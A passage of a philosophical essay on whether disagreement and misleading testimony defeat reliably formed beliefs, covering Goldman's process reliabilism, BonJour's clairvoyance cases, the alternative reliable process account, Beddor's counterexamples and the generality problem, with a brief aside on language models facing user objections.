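# Does disagreement defeat a reliably formed belief when the believer cannot check its reliability?

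## How can a belief be justified if the believer cannot tell why, and how can it lose that justification?

Whether a belief is justified is a separate question from whether it is true. A traveller who carefully reads a misprinted timetable has a justified but false belief about when the train leaves. A man who talks himself into believing that his lottery ticket will win has no justification for the belief, even if the ticket does win. A belief can also lose its justification. Suppose a woman justifiably believes that the library is open on Mondays because she remembers the notice on its door, and then a librarian tells her that the hours have changed. Most people would say that she should now drop the belief, or at least hold it less firmly, even if the librarian turned out to be mistaken.

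The library case looks easy to explain if justification depends on what the believer can find by reflection, since she will find the librarian's remark. It is harder to explain if justification depends on how her belief was formed, because nothing the librarian says can change how it was formed.

### Reliability without access

According to process reliabilism, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman (1979) gave the theory its standard form in *What Is Justified Belief?* He first considered principles that ignored what caused a belief, such as the principle that a belief is justified if the person is psychologically incapable of doubting it. His counterexample was a Nixon loyalist who could not doubt the President's honesty throughout Watergate, whatever came to light. Goldman thought such principles fail because a belief could satisfy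 them and still come from a bad source. He counted wishful thinking, guesswork, confused reasoning and hasty generalisation as bad sources, and perception, memory, good reasoning and introspection as good ones. He proposed that the difference is how often the resulting beliefs are true.

Justification on this view comes in degrees. Someone who sees a mountain goat from thirty yards has a better justified belief than someone who glimpses it far off, because long-distance glimpses mislead people more often. Goldman gave no exact threshold for justification because the ordinary notion has none either. He did not require perfect reliability, so a justified belief can be false. He meant a process to be a type of mental operation that turns inputs into beliefs. It has to be a type because a single act of seeing has no success rate.

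Reasoning needs its own clause, since flawless deduction from false premises will still yield falsehoods. Goldman called a process conditionally reliable if, whenever it starts from true beliefs, enough of the beliefs it leads to are true as well. A belief is then justified in either of two ways:

- a reliable process that takes no beliefs as input, such as seeing, produced it; or
- a conditionally reliable process produced it from other beliefs, and those beliefs are themselves justified.

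Neither clause requires the believer to know that it holds. Goldman says explicitly that a person may lack "privileged access" to whether her belief is justified, as she may to many other facts about herself.

Access is the believer's ability to tell, by reflection, what justifies her belief or that it is justified. Internalism is the view that justification depends only on what the believer has access to, or only on her mental states. Externalism is the denial of internalism. Process reliabilism is an externalist theory, so it departed from a long internalist tradition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* separates a weak access requirement from a strong one. On the weak requirement, a belief is justified only if the believer can become aware, by reflecting, of some essential part of what justifies it. On the strong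 requirement, she must also be able to become aware that this part justifies it.

Two bird-watchers each believe that a small brown bird in the reeds is a sedge warbler. One has watched birds for thirty years and her snap identifications are nearly always right, but when asked how she knew, she can say only that it looked like one. The other bought his binoculars last week and takes most small brown birds for sedge warblers. This time both are right. According to process reliabilism, only the expert's belief is justified, because her way of identifying birds usually succeeds and his usually fails.

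It is harder to tell them apart using an access requirement. Both seem to meet the weak one, since each can reflect and notice how the bird looked, but to fail the strong one, since neither can tell by reflection that this look is a good sign of a sedge warbler. The internalist can reply that thirty years in the field will have left the expert with memories of being proved right, which she can call up.

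In Goldman's example, a person formed a belief on compelling evidence but has since forgotten the evidence and can no longer defend the belief. Goldman held that it is still justified, because good evidence produced it and memory preserved it. He also wanted to allow that small children and animals can have justified beliefs, though they have no views about the sources of their beliefs.

Internalists object to reliabilism with cases like that of Renée, described in *Reliabilism and its Rivals* (Beddor 2026). Her life seems ordinary to her, but a demon produces all her perceptual experiences, and there is no coffee cup where she seems to see one. Perception is unreliable in her world, yet many people judge her as justified as anyone else with the same experiences, which suggests that how things look from the inside matters to justification. Some reliabilists reply that justification depends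 on how reliable perception is in normal conditions, and others that Renée is blameless but not justified. This unresolved dispute is about whether reliability is necessary for justification, while defeat bears on whether it is sufficient.

### How justification goes away

Beddor (2015) gives what he calls a stock example in *Process Reliabilism's Troubles with Defeat*. Consuela sees a red vase in good light and believes there is a red vase in front of her. Later, a usually reliable informant tells her that she is looking at a white vase with a red light shining on it. He is wrong, but Consuela has no reason to distrust him. She disregards him and keeps her belief.

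The simplest version of process reliabilism holds that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. On this view, Consuela's belief is justified before the informant speaks because it comes from vision in good light. It still comes from vision in good light after he speaks, so it should be just as justified. Most people disagree, because they think she can't reasonably ignore what he said.

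Most reliabilists agree, and so they split the theory in two. Prima facie justification is the justification a belief has before one counts defeaters, and ultima facie justification is whatever remains after one has counted them. A defeater is something that weakens or removes the justification a belief would otherwise have. The amended theory reads:

> A belief is ultima facie justified if and only if (i) a reliable process produced it and (ii) nothing defeats it.

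The second clause is the no-defeater condition. Consuela's belief meets clause (i) throughout, and stops meeting clause (ii) when the informant speaks.

The informant's remark gives Consuela two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater supports the claim that a belief is false, as "the vase is white" does here. An undercutting defeater supports the claim that the belief's basis is inadequate, as the information that a red light is shining on the vase does. Red things are still red under red light, so the light gives her no reason to think the vase isn't red, but it does give her a reason not to judge the colour by how the vase looks. If the informant had mentioned only the light, she would have had only an undercutting defeater.

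Another kind of defeater, called a higher-order defeater, suggests that the believer has judged her evidence badly. Suppose a doctor settles on a diagnosis from a set of test results, then realises that she has been awake for thirty hours and that doctors in that state often misread such results. She has learned nothing new about the patient, and the results are as good a basis for a diagnosis as before, but she now has reason to doubt her reading of them.

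A defeater can remove a belief's justification even if it is misleading. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* describes a well-known case in which a witness sees Tom Grabit steal a library book, but Tom's mother says that Tom is out of town and that his identical twin was at the library. She is a compulsive liar, and there is no twin. If the witness never hears her claim, he keeps his justification. If she tells him and he has no reason to doubt her, he loses his justification. If he later finds out that she lied, he regains it, and philosophers call this new information a defeater-defeater. His justification therefore changes with what he hears, although his eyesight and the theft stay the same.

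The no-defeater condition also creates a problem for reliabilists. Goldman wanted to explain justification without using words such as "justified", "evidence" or "reason", and "defeated" clearly belongs on that list. Unless reliabilists can define defeat in terms of processes and truth, their account of justification is partly circular. Goldman tried to define it with the alternative reliable process account, on which a belief is defeated if another reliable process available to the believer would have led her not to hold it. Reliabilists could also try to drop the condition by arguing that Consuela's process changed from plain seeing to seeing while disregarding testimony, and that the new process is unreliable. Whether that works depends on how finely one may describe a process, a question philosophers call the generality problem.

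### Four clairvoyants

The best-known attack on externalism is Laurence BonJour's *Externalist Theories of Empirical Knowledge* (1980), published a year after Goldman's paper. BonJour returned to the subject in a 1985 book, and Hauptli (2013) goes through the book's cases one by one in *Supplement to Lectures on BonJour's Structure of Empirical Knowledge*. BonJour's immediate target was David Armstrong, who compared a believer to a thermometer and held that a basic belief is justified if a law-like connection guarantees that whoever has it is right. BonJour imagined four people whose clairvoyance meets that standard, each of whom comes to believe by clairvoyance that the President is in New York.

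Samantha has evidence that the President is somewhere else. Casper has tested his power many times and never confirmed it. Maud's friends have given her massive evidence that clairvoyance does not exist. Norman has no evidence for or against his having the power, and no other evidence about where the President is.

BonJour thought none of the four was justified. An externalist can agree about the first three with only modest changes to the theory. Samantha has a rebutting defeater. Casper and Maud have undercutting ones, since what they know suggests that beliefs of this kind are unreliable. BonJour himself amended Armstrong's account to require that the believer have no cogent reasons for thinking either that the belief is false or that the law-like connection fails to hold. He also conceded that Goldman's theory, with its clause about other available processes, already gives the right result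 for all three.

Norman is different because, as BonJour describes him, he has no counter-evidence to which a no-defeater condition could apply. BonJour considered two possibilities. If Norman believes that he is clairvoyant, he believes something extraordinary for no reason, and his belief about the President has the same fault. If he doesn't believe it, then from his perspective he has no way of knowing where the President is, so he should treat the belief as a stray hunch and drop it. BonJour then supposed that Norman also believes, on ordinary grounds, that the Attorney General is in Chicago, and has to bet on one of the two beliefs. BonJour said the rational bet is on the Attorney General, even though Norman's clairvoyance never errs.

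The second possibility proves less than it seems to. Hauptli quotes a reply from Robert Fogelin about the sense by which people can tell how their limbs are arranged. Most people have never heard of this sense, and if they believe that humans have exactly five senses, they hold a view incompatible with it. They cannot explain how they can tell, without looking, that their legs are slightly apart, yet nobody calls them irresponsible for believing it. If lacking an account of its source were enough to make a belief unjustified, many beliefs about one's own posture would be unjustified, along with Norman's.

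Reliabilists who agree with BonJour that Norman's belief is unjustified disagree about why. In his 1986 book *Epistemology and Cognition*, Goldman argued that BonJour's description is hard to take at face value, because a grown man with a clairvoyant power would by now have noticed beliefs that came to him with no apparent source and turned out true. Norman has noticed none, so he ought to infer that he has no such power. On this account, his belief is prima facie justified and then defeated.

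In 2009, Jack Lyons denied that Norman's belief has even prima facie justification. He held that reliability justifies a non-inferential belief only if the belief comes from what he called a primal system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) gives his two conditions for such a system: its outputs do not result from a train of reasoning open to introspection, and it develops through a combination of learning and innate constraints. Eyesight meets these conditions, but Norman's power does not, since on Lyons's reading of the story it sounds like the result of radioactive waste or a surgeon's prank.

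Beddor describes a test case for each side. Lyons's is Nyrmoon, a member of an alien species that evolved clairvoyance as an ordinary sense. Nyrmoon has never thought about whether it is reliable, yet he seems justified, and Lyons attributes the difference from Norman to the origin of the faculty. But readers may naturally assume that Nyrmoon has used the faculty for years and lives among others who use it, which would give him the background evidence that Norman lacks. Beddor's own case is an infant version of Norman who believes by clairvoyance that his father is in the kitchen. The baby has had no chance to notice a missing track record, so he cannot make the inference Goldman describes. Beddor is inclined to call the baby's belief justified, but admits that others may feel something is still wrong. *Norman and Truetemp Revisited Reliabilistically* (2016) defends a view related to Goldman's,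 on which a specific kind of higher-order defeat explains the cases of both Norman and Truetemp, a man who has accurate thoughts about the temperature because a surgeon secretly put a device in his head.

The infant is the more telling case because it removes the evidence Norman should have noticed but keeps the odd origin of the power. It also poses a harder problem for the externalist. On Lyons's account, the problem with Norman's belief is the history of his faculty, which he need know nothing about, whereas on Goldman's it is what Norman could work out from his own point of view.

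### Does the no-defeater condition bring access back?

According to process reliabilism, Consuela's first belief about the vase is justified if her eyes work, even if she has no opinion about her eyesight. The informant then tells her something false, which changes her perspective but not her eyes, the light or the vase. If her belief could be justified without any contribution from her perspective, why should a change in her perspective take that justification away?

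BonJour replies that the believer's perspective mattered from the start. He took Samantha, Casper and Maud to illustrate a general principle, that "external or objective reliability is not enough to offset subjective irrationality". On his view, an externalist who calls these three unjustified has accepted the principle, which also applies to Norman. Internalists therefore object that the no-defeater condition brings back a requirement of access. Many externalists have added a condition of this kind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies at least one internal condition in each of the theories of Goldman, William Alston, Alvin Plantinga and Robert Nozick, roughly that the believer must not have a negative view of her own belief. For Nozick, a person knows something only if she does not believe that her belief fails to track the truth.

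Taken literally, the charge fails because access is an ability, and the no-defeater condition does not require it. The condition requires the absence of defeaters, and even someone who cannot reflect at all can lack them. For example, an infant who sees a dog meets the condition because the infant has no reason to distrust its own eyes, even though it cannot say or think anything about the condition.

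Goldman considered requiring that a believer also believe her process to be reliable, but rejected the idea. His example was Jones, whose parents tell him, falsely but with apparent authority, that almost all his memories of being seven are mistaken. Jones still believes what he remembers. Goldman agreed that these beliefs are unjustified, although genuine memory produced them. The requirement might not rule them out, because Jones may well believe that his memory is reliable despite what his parents said. A stricter version would require that a reliable process also produced this further belief. That would deny justified beliefs to animals and young children, and Goldman saw no reason why the justification of a belief about a belief should carry over to the belief itself.

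A status can arise under one set of conditions and be lost under another. Epistemology took the word "defeasible" from law, where H. L. A. Hart applied it to contracts. Offer, acceptance and consideration make a contract, but fraud can void it. The parties do not have to prove that there was no fraud before they have a contract.

The analogy doesn't fully answer the charge, though. A lawyer can explain that fraud voids a contract because the deceived party never properly agreed to it. The reliabilist needs a comparable explanation of why the informant's false remark counts against Consuela's belief. One option is to say that holding a belief against one's own evidence is irrational, however reliable its source. But a reliabilist who says this accepts BonJour's principle, and must then explain why having no supporting reasons at all, as in Norman's case, is not a similar fault. Another option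 is to say that people who ignore such remarks tend to go wrong. This would explain defeat in terms of truth and error alone, but the tendency has to be shown, and in this case Consuela keeps a true belief by ignoring the informant. Goldman admitted that Jones, likewise, would have exchanged some true beliefs for suspended judgment by listening to his parents. A reliabilist could also deny that Consuela's belief is defeated, and say that she is stubborn but her belief is still justified.

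Consuela's informant names a specific source of error, but often another person simply holds the opposite view. The hardest version involves an epistemic peer, someone equally well informed and equally competent on the question. In the usual example, two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic work out their shares of a restaurant bill, and one gets 43 while the other gets 45. On the conciliatory response, each should move towards the other's answer or suspend judgment, because before they compared results neither had any reason to think the other more likely to be wrong. On the steadfast response, a person may at least sometimes keep her belief, for instance when she is the one who did the sum correctly. The case is awkward for a reliabilist because both friends used a process that is usually right, and neither can tell by reflection which of them made the mistake.

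The question is pressing for language models because a user can object to an answer immediately, with or without reasons, and the model may be unable to check how reliable the process behind the answer is. If reliability alone settles justification, a bare "that's wrong" should make no difference to an answer that a reliable process produced. If objections can defeat such an answer, there must be some difference between the objections that do and those that don't.

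## Is a belief defeated when another reliable process would have changed it?

Goldman looked for that difference in what else the believer could have done with her information. Consuela looked at the vase and believed her eyes. She could also have believed the informant, and believing usually reliable informants mostly leads to true beliefs. If she had done both, she would have stopped believing that the vase is red. Goldman proposed that this is what it takes for her belief to be defeated.

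The proposal is the alternative reliable process account (ARP). It supplies the definition of defeat that the no-defeater condition needs, and so completes what Beddor calls the two-step theory. In his wording, slightly changed, ARP reads:

> A person's belief that p is defeated at a given time if and only if a reliable or conditionally reliable process is available to her then, and she would not have believed p if she had used it in addition to the process she did use.

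The words "as well as" mean that the test can apply even if Consuela keeps trusting her eyes. The words "not believing p" cover both suspending judgment and believing the opposite. Graham and Lyons, in *The Structure of Defeat* (2021), point out that agnosticism is often the right response to a defeater.

### Jones and his parents

Jones went on trusting his memories of being seven after his parents told him not to. Parents are usually right about their children's early years, so believing one's parents on that subject is a reliable process. It would have given Jones the belief that his memories of that year are mostly false, and a short step of reasoning from that belief would have made him stop believing, say, that he broke his wrist that summer. Because this reasoning starts from a belief, it can be only conditionally reliable, which is why ARP has to include conditionally reliable processes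 as well as reliable ones. Jones could have used both processes and would then have dropped the belief about his wrist, so ARP implies that the belief is defeated.

The parents made the story up, but believing them is still a reliable process because most of the beliefs it produces are true. Jones doesn't need an opinion about how reliable his memory or his parents are. He only needs to have heard them and to be capable of taking their word. A defender of ARP can therefore answer the charge that the no-defeater condition brings back an access requirement. Jones's belief is defeated by a fact about the processes available to him, and he may be unaware of that fact.

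ARP also avoids words such as "reason" and "evidence", as Goldman requires. The requirement prevents circularity, and Beddor mentions another motive for it. Two beliefs that are alike in every non-epistemic respect, including how they came about and how often such beliefs are true, presumably can't differ in whether they are justified. The reason is obvious if justification just consists in non-epistemic facts.

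### The competent person you haven't asked

Beddor quotes an objection that Jonathan Kvanvig made in 2007. Suppose you know something, and a competent person disagrees with you about it. Asking her and believing her answer is a reliable process that would have changed your mind. ARP then seems to imply that your belief is defeated, even though you have never heard her opinion. Some competent person disagrees with most beliefs on any disputed subject, so ARP would leave very few of those beliefs justified.

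Goldman had already ruled this out in 1979. He thought it implausible that a person ought to use every available process if that includes "gathering new evidence", since a belief can be justified even if further research would have overturned it. He meant only processes such as "calling previously acquired evidence to mind" and working out what it implies. Asking a stranger gathers new evidence, so it doesn't count. In his 2026 book, Beddor builds this restriction into the definition of availability, so that a process is available if the person is able to use it with only her current states as inputs. With that restriction, it is hard to see how ARP could imply that Hilary Kornblith's physicist, who never hears a colleague's objection, has a defeated belief.

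For disagreement, the restriction separates opinions a person has heard from opinions she hasn't. A chemist has no defeater merely because a colleague would dispute her result. Once the colleague tells her so, she has taken in the remark and can credit it without doing research. Under ARP, whether her belief is defeated then depends on what would have happened had she credited it, and that depends partly on her character. A timid chemist might abandon the result at once, while a bolder one would give the remark the same weight and keep her belief. It would be odd if the same remark from the same colleague defeated only the timid chemist's belief.

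### Harry, who is not thinking about Unger

Beddor (2015) uses this dependence on how a person would react to construct counterexamples to ARP. In one of them, Harry sees a tree and believes that there is a tree in front of him. He can also accurately predict what the philosopher Peter Unger, who was a radical sceptic in 1975, would have advised anyone to believe in any situation that year. Harry thinks so highly of the Unger of 1975 that he suspends judgment whenever he realises Unger would advise him to. At the moment he isn't thinking about Unger, and he hasn't had a sceptical thought in a very long time.

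Harry's talent is a reliable process, because his beliefs about Unger's advice are true. Using it requires no new evidence, so Goldman's restriction doesn't exclude it. If Harry had used it, he would have stopped believing in the tree, so ARP implies that his belief is defeated. Beddor thinks the belief is plainly justified, and this seems right, because Harry sees the tree clearly and has no reason to doubt that it is there.

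Harry's talent for predicting Unger yields beliefs about Unger, not about trees. One could therefore repair the proposal by requiring that the alternative process itself yield an attitude towards the belief in question, or that it end that belief directly. Beddor rejects both requirements because Harry's predicting and obeying Unger can be treated as a single process, which he calls the Unger Emulator. This process leads directly from Harry's situation to suspended judgment about the tree, and it never produces a false belief because it produces no beliefs.

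Perhaps a process that never yields a belief shouldn't count as reliable, so Beddor replaces Unger with Shmunger, who has true beliefs about mathematics, physics and history and is a sceptic only about trees. Harry's twin, Larry, can predict Shmunger's advice and always follows it. If Larry used this process widely, he would form many true beliefs and no false ones. Had he used it for the tree he is looking at, he would have suspended judgment.

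Another repair is to require that the process be reliable on the subject at hand, since Larry's is not a reliable guide to trees. But the subject would have to be narrower than trees, because Shmunger could be trustworthy about trees in general and doubt only birches seen from a certain angle. If the subject is too narrow, ARP no longer covers the case it was designed for, because Consuela's informant is reliable about many things but wrong about the colour of this particular vase.

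### Clarence, who will not believe Victor

Harry's belief counts as defeated when it shouldn't. Beddor's other case is meant to show the opposite error, in which a belief should count as defeated but doesn't. Masha, who is usually reliable, tells Clarence that her department will have a job opening in the fall, and he believes her. Later Victor, who heads the department, tells him that budget constraints have ended the search. Clarence has no good reason to think Victor unreliable, but he hates Victor so much that he disbelieves everything Victor says, and no amount of reflection would change this. So he still expects the opening.

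Intuitively, Victor's statement defeats Clarence's belief. Yet Clarence seems to have no available process that would lead him from Victor's statement to giving up the belief. He can certainly believe what people tell him, but describing the process in this more general way doesn't seem to help. Only Masha and Victor have spoken to him about the job. He can't bring himself to believe Victor, and believing Masha is how he formed the belief.

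If we count asking someone else in the department as a process available to him, we give up Goldman's restriction, and Kvanvig's competent disagreer again defeats everyone's beliefs. It also wouldn't be enough, because we can add to the story that nobody else knows anything about the search.

Beddor later withdrew this half of his attack in *Reasons for Reliabilism* (2021). He now thinks rewording ARP saves it from the Clarence case. The account should depend on what an available process is disposed to do when it receives the person's current states as inputs, not on what would happen if the person used it. A wine glass wrapped in foam is disposed to break when dropped, though it wouldn't break if someone dropped it now. Similarly, Clarence's general process of believing testimony is disposed to end his belief, but his mistrust of Victor masks that disposition. The rewording doesn't help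 with Harry, because his talent and reverence are disposed to do exactly what they would do if he used them.

### Defeaters that are defeated in turn

Beddor raises two further problems for ARP, both about the quality of what defeats a belief. In his example, Lori sees a red wall and believes it is red. Sal, who is generally reliable, mentions hidden red lights. Then Anne, who is also reliable, gives Lori convincing but misleading testimony that Sal is a compulsive liar. Lori should now regain her justification, just as the witness in the library case did when he learned that Tom Grabit's mother had lied. But ARP implies that her belief remains defeated, because Sal is in fact reliable and Lori could still take his word, which would end her belief.

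Richard Fumerton found the other problem in 1988. Some alternative processes are inferences, like Jones's step from his parents' story to giving up a memory, and an inference has to start from a belief. Fumerton asked what justification that belief needs. If it needs none, a groundless belief that red lights were shining on the wall would defeat Lori's well-founded belief about the wall. Beddor thinks she should drop the belief about the lights and keep the one about the wall. If the starting belief must be ultima facie justified, the account is circular, because ARP uses ultima facie justification to explain defeat and the two-step theory uses defeat to explain ultima facie justification.

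### What the believer would have had warrant to believe

Beddor ended his 2015 paper by suggesting that a belief is defeated when the person has a good enough reason to abandon it. This gives the right results, since Clarence has such a reason and Harry does not. But "good reason" is an epistemic term, which reliabilists would also have to define.

Graham and Lyons accept that the two cases expose a flaw in ARP, but not that reliabilists need to talk about reasons. Under ARP, defeat depends on what the person would have believed had she used the other process. But even if that process is reliable, she may draw a bad conclusion from its result or react to it irrationally. Harry, for example, would give up a perfectly good belief about a tree because of a true belief about Unger, and Clarence would ignore sound testimony. Graham and Lyons therefore make defeat depend instead on what she would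 have had warrant to believe.

By a warrant they mean prima facie justification for believing something, whether or not one believes it. Suppose you justifiably believe that the previous tenants left no furniture in a flat, and you open the door and see furniture. Seeing it gives you a warrant to believe that there is furniture there, even if you somehow fail to form the belief. Graham and Lyons prefer "warrant" to "reason" because they take a reason to be something a belief is based on, and perceptual beliefs may be justified without being based on anything further. Their definition, in slightly different words, is:

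> A person has a prima facie warrant for believing p at a given time if and only if she then has available a cognitive process of the sort that confers prima facie justification, and that process, taking only her current states as inputs, either outputs p or probably would if she used it.

A rebutting defeater for her belief that p is then a warrant to believe that p is false. An undercutting defeater is a warrant to believe that her warrants for p are inadequate.

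Clause (b) keeps Goldman's restriction, so an unopened encyclopaedia doesn't give its owner warrant for everything printed in it. The clause also refers to a process producing p, rather than producing the belief that p. For example, when someone looks at two equal lines in an illusion she knows, her visual system may output that they are unequal even though she doesn't believe it.

A reliable process can be more or less available to a person. Chuck believes that he has never owned a weapon, but his parents once gave him Chinese throwing stars for his birthday. His belief loses much of its justification if he would remember them after three seconds' thought, but very little if he would first need to concentrate for a long time and watch a few ninja films. Presumably, a half-forgotten objection should also weaken a belief's justification more when it is easier to recall.

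Harry's talent outputs the claim that Unger would advise him to suspend judgment. This claim is true, and he has warrant for it. But it isn't the claim that there is no tree, or that his eyesight is an inadequate guide to trees. The suspended judgment that would follow isn't a claim, so he can't have warrant to believe it. By the definition, then, Harry has neither kind of defeater, and the same goes for Larry and Shmunger.

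The result depends on the fact that nothing in the story suggests Harry's high opinion of Unger is justified. If Harry had good grounds for thinking that Unger's advice tracks the quality of people's evidence, he could infer from the advice that his grounds for believing in the tree are poor. He would then have warrant for that conclusion, and so an undercutting defeater. This seems right, because it makes Unger's sceptical opinion matter exactly when Harry has grounds for treating it as expert opinion.

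Clarence's case is harder. He has heard Victor's statement, and having heard it is one of the states he is already in. Believing what people say is a process of the right sort. Applied to Victor's statement, it would produce the claim that the department has cancelled the search, which contradicts Clarence's belief. Clarence would never accept that claim, but an output need not become a belief. Clause (b) therefore gives the desired verdict if clause (a) is satisfied.

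### Is a process available to someone who cannot bring himself to use it?

Whether clause (a) is satisfied depends on what "available" means, and Graham and Lyons don't settle this for Clarence. They say Beddor's idea of availability is open to serious objections but decline to pursue them. If a process is available to Clarence only when he can apply it to the statement in question, he has no warrant from Victor, and the repair fails on the case that prompted it.

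Beddor's definition of availability as the ability to use a process leaves the same question open, because "ability" has a broad sense and a narrow one. In the broad sense, a swimmer tied to a chair can swim because she has learned how, though she can't swim right now. Clarence can believe testimony in this broad sense. If that is enough, the process is available to him, and what Victor said defeats his belief. Beddor's remark about masked dispositions also relies on the broad sense, since it treats the hatred as blocking an ability Clarence still has.

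The broad sense has a reasonable limit. Suppose Victor had spoken to Clarence in Hungarian, which Clarence doesn't understand. Clarence would still have his general ability to believe what people tell him, but he would have no process disposed to get from those sounds to a claim about the job search. He would lack the relevant competence, whereas in the original case he has it and hatred stops him from using it. Victor's remark in Hungarian would therefore not defeat Clarence's belief, which is the right result.

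But the broad reading has an awkward consequence. Imagine someone who, unlike Clarence, has never learned to take anybody's word for anything. He has no process of believing testimony for his distrust to mask. If he misreads a notice and three honest people tell him so, none of them gives him a warrant, and his belief is as well justified as before. Yet someone who distrusts only one person can lose justification through that person's testimony. A reliabilist might reply that any normal adult has the general competence to believe testimony, even if it is deeply buried. That is probably true of actual people, but it doesn't explain why the imaginary man should be better off without that competence.

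### Beddor's reasons

Beddor's 2021 essay returns to the suggestion that defeat is a matter of reasons and supplies the missing definition of a reason. His view, Reasons Reliabilism, holds that a person's reasons are the inputs to her reliable processes. A state other than a belief is a prima facie reason for her to believe p if a reliable process available to her is disposed, given that state, to produce a belief in p. Lori's experience of a red-looking wall is a reason to believe that the wall is red, because her vision is reliable and is disposed to turn such experiences into such beliefs. For inference, Beddor adds that if a person has a prima facie reason to believe p, and a conditionally reliable process available to her is disposed to lead from p to q, then p is a prima facie reason for her to believe q.

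Beddor then borrows the structure of defeat from John Pollock, who spent some thirty years working out how reasons defeat one another. Pollock was an internalist, but his structure doesn't depend on that. Each line of reasoning starts as "in" at level 0. At each later level a line is in if no line that was in at the level before defeats it, and out otherwise. A line is ultimately undefeated if from some level onwards it is always in. In Lori's case Anne's testimony attacks Sal's, and Sal's attacks the look of the wall:

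| Level | Look of the wall | Sal's testimony | Anne's testimony |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | in | in | in |
| 1 | out | out | in |
| 2 and above | in | out | in |

Anne's testimony has no defeater, so it is in at every level and keeps Sal's testimony out from level 1 on. The look of the wall goes out at level 1, because Sal's testimony was in at level 0, and comes back in at level 2, once Sal's testimony is out. So Lori's belief about the wall is justified after all, as it should be. Beddor's account also avoids Fumerton's circle, because it defines prima facie reasons by processes and their reliability, without mentioning defeat, and then defines defeat in terms of prima facie reasons.

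Beddor independently reached an account close to that of Graham and Lyons. He says that they avoid the notion of reasons, while he defines it. They also leave open what confers prima facie justification, while he says that reliability does. He worries that a definition based on what a process would produce could face new counterexamples like Harry's, so he refers to what a process is disposed to produce. This change makes no difference in Harry's own case, because both accounts require the process to produce a claim against his belief before the belief is defeated.

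Beddor tests this requirement with another philosopher, Elijah, who thinks that trees don't exist but is right about astronomy, geography and physics. Suppose that Harry would come to believe whatever he predicted Elijah would advise. This process is reliable overall, and it would lead him to believe that there is no tree. Beddor accepts that Harry then has a rebutting defeater for his belief. He argues that Harry also has a defeater for that defeater, because long experience gives him reason to think that when he seems to see a tree, there is one. This reply should work for Harry, but it depends on his past experience. An infant with the same process, looking at its first tree, would have no experience to count against the defeater. The case also applies to Graham and Lyons, because Harry has a warrant to believe that there is no tree on their definition too. They leave the full treatment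 of defeated defeaters for another occasion.

### Where the debate stands

In his 2026 book, Beddor still regards ARP's problems as serious. He considers adding "should" to it, so that a process defeats a belief only if the person could and should have used it. Harry's belief would then be undefeated, because he has no reason to consult Unger. But this "should" is epistemic, and ARP was supposed to avoid epistemic terms.

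Beddor also considers the simplest way of combining reliabilism with its traditional rival, evidentialism, the view that a belief is justified when the believer's evidence supports it. The combined view requires both that a reliable process produced the belief and that the person's total evidence supports it. Consuela's total evidence includes what the informant said, so her belief fails the second requirement. Beddor finds this view unsatisfying because nobody has explained, in terms a reliabilist can accept, what it is to possess evidence or for evidence to support a belief. It is also unclear why support by total evidence should matter, unless it is because beliefs with such support tend to be true. In that case the requirement matters only because of reliability, so it should follow from reliabilism and not be an extra condition.

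His 2021 essay raises another objection, which bears directly on disagreement. Tom finds a sound proof of a theorem in logic. His highly accomplished professor tells him that the proof contains a mistake, and he ignores her. Her testimony seems to defeat his belief. But if "supports" means "makes sufficiently probable", Tom's evidence supports the theorem whatever she says, because a theorem of logic is certain to be true on any evidence. Beddor's own account implies that the belief is defeated, because Tom's reliable process of believing experts is disposed to produce the belief that his proof is no guide to the truth.

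The book presents Reasons Reliabilism as one of two promising ways forward. The other explains justification by evidential probabilities, evidential probabilities by justified degrees of confidence, and justified degrees of confidence by reliability. Beddor describes his overall attitude to reliabilism as cautious optimism, which seems fair for defeat as well. The warrant and reasons accounts both imply that Harry's belief is not defeated. They also both imply that Clarence's belief is defeated, if a process can be available to him even when he can't bring himself to use it.

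Both also require that believing what somebody says be a reliable process, and whether it is reliable depends on how one describes it. If the process is believing this particular speaker, then the story told by Tom Grabit's mother, a compulsive liar, doesn't defeat the witness's belief, although most people think it removes his justification. If the process is believing people one has no grounds to distrust, then her story does defeat his belief, provided that such people are usually right. Beddor leans towards the broader description but doesn't insist on it.

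On that description, whether an objection defeats a belief depends on how honest and competent the people around the believer generally are, which she may be unable to check. Suppose two women look at identical red vases and hear the same false remark about a red light. One is in a town of honest people, and the other is in a town where, unknown to her, most people lie to visitors. The remark defeats the first woman's belief. In the second town, believing people is not a reliable process, so the remark gives the woman there no warrant and her belief is not defeated, even though both women have the same grounds for listening. An internalist will take this as a reason to reject the account. A consistent reliabilist can accept it, because she already holds that one person's belief can be justified and another's unjustified even when everything seems the same to both, and the account applies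 that principle to defeat.

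## Does ignoring an objection make a reliable way of forming beliefs unreliable?

ARP and the accounts that replaced it treat the source of Consuela's belief as reliable and add a separate condition to explain why the belief loses its justification. A reliabilist might hope to do without that condition. Once Consuela disregards her informant, perhaps she is no longer simply trusting her eyes but trusting them against the word of someone who is usually right, and people who do that are often wrong. If that correctly describes how she holds her belief, simple process reliabilism already implies that the belief is unjustified.

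### Which process produced the belief?

Reliabilism faces the generality problem because the process that forms a belief has many correct descriptions. *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (Conee and Feldman 1998) describes a woman, Smith, who looks out of a window, sees a maple and believes that there is a maple near the house. Only types of process have success rates, and what happened in Smith's eyes and brain belongs to countless types. It is a case of forming a belief by sight, of judging a tree's species from the shape of its leaves, and of identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, since the window is solid. People usually fail to identify trees behind solid obstructions, and Smith succeeds only because glass is transparent. Until reliabilists explain which type counts, their theory implies nothing about Smith's belief.

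Conee and Feldman set three conditions for a solution. First, the rule that picks out the relevant type must be general. Saying that a horse of "the suitable type" wins each race, and then calling each winner's type suitable, explains nothing. Second, the reliability of the types must match how justified the resulting beliefs seem. Third, the rule must not simply rename another theory of justification, for example by recognising only two types, belief based on adequate evidence and belief based on inadequate evidence.

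They thought the prospects for meeting all three were "worse than bleak". Everyday categories are too broad, because you can tell from a hasty glance that there is a tree in the yard but not how many leaves it has. You can add details about distance and light, but the viewer might still be drunk, or might be expecting visual trickery, as Consuela has been given a reason to do.

Beddor calls the proposal about Consuela the Typing Defence. In his version, her belief comes from a process that takes in a visual experience and testimony that the experience is misleading, and produces a belief in what the experience shows. If people who give such testimony are usually right, the process will often produce false beliefs.

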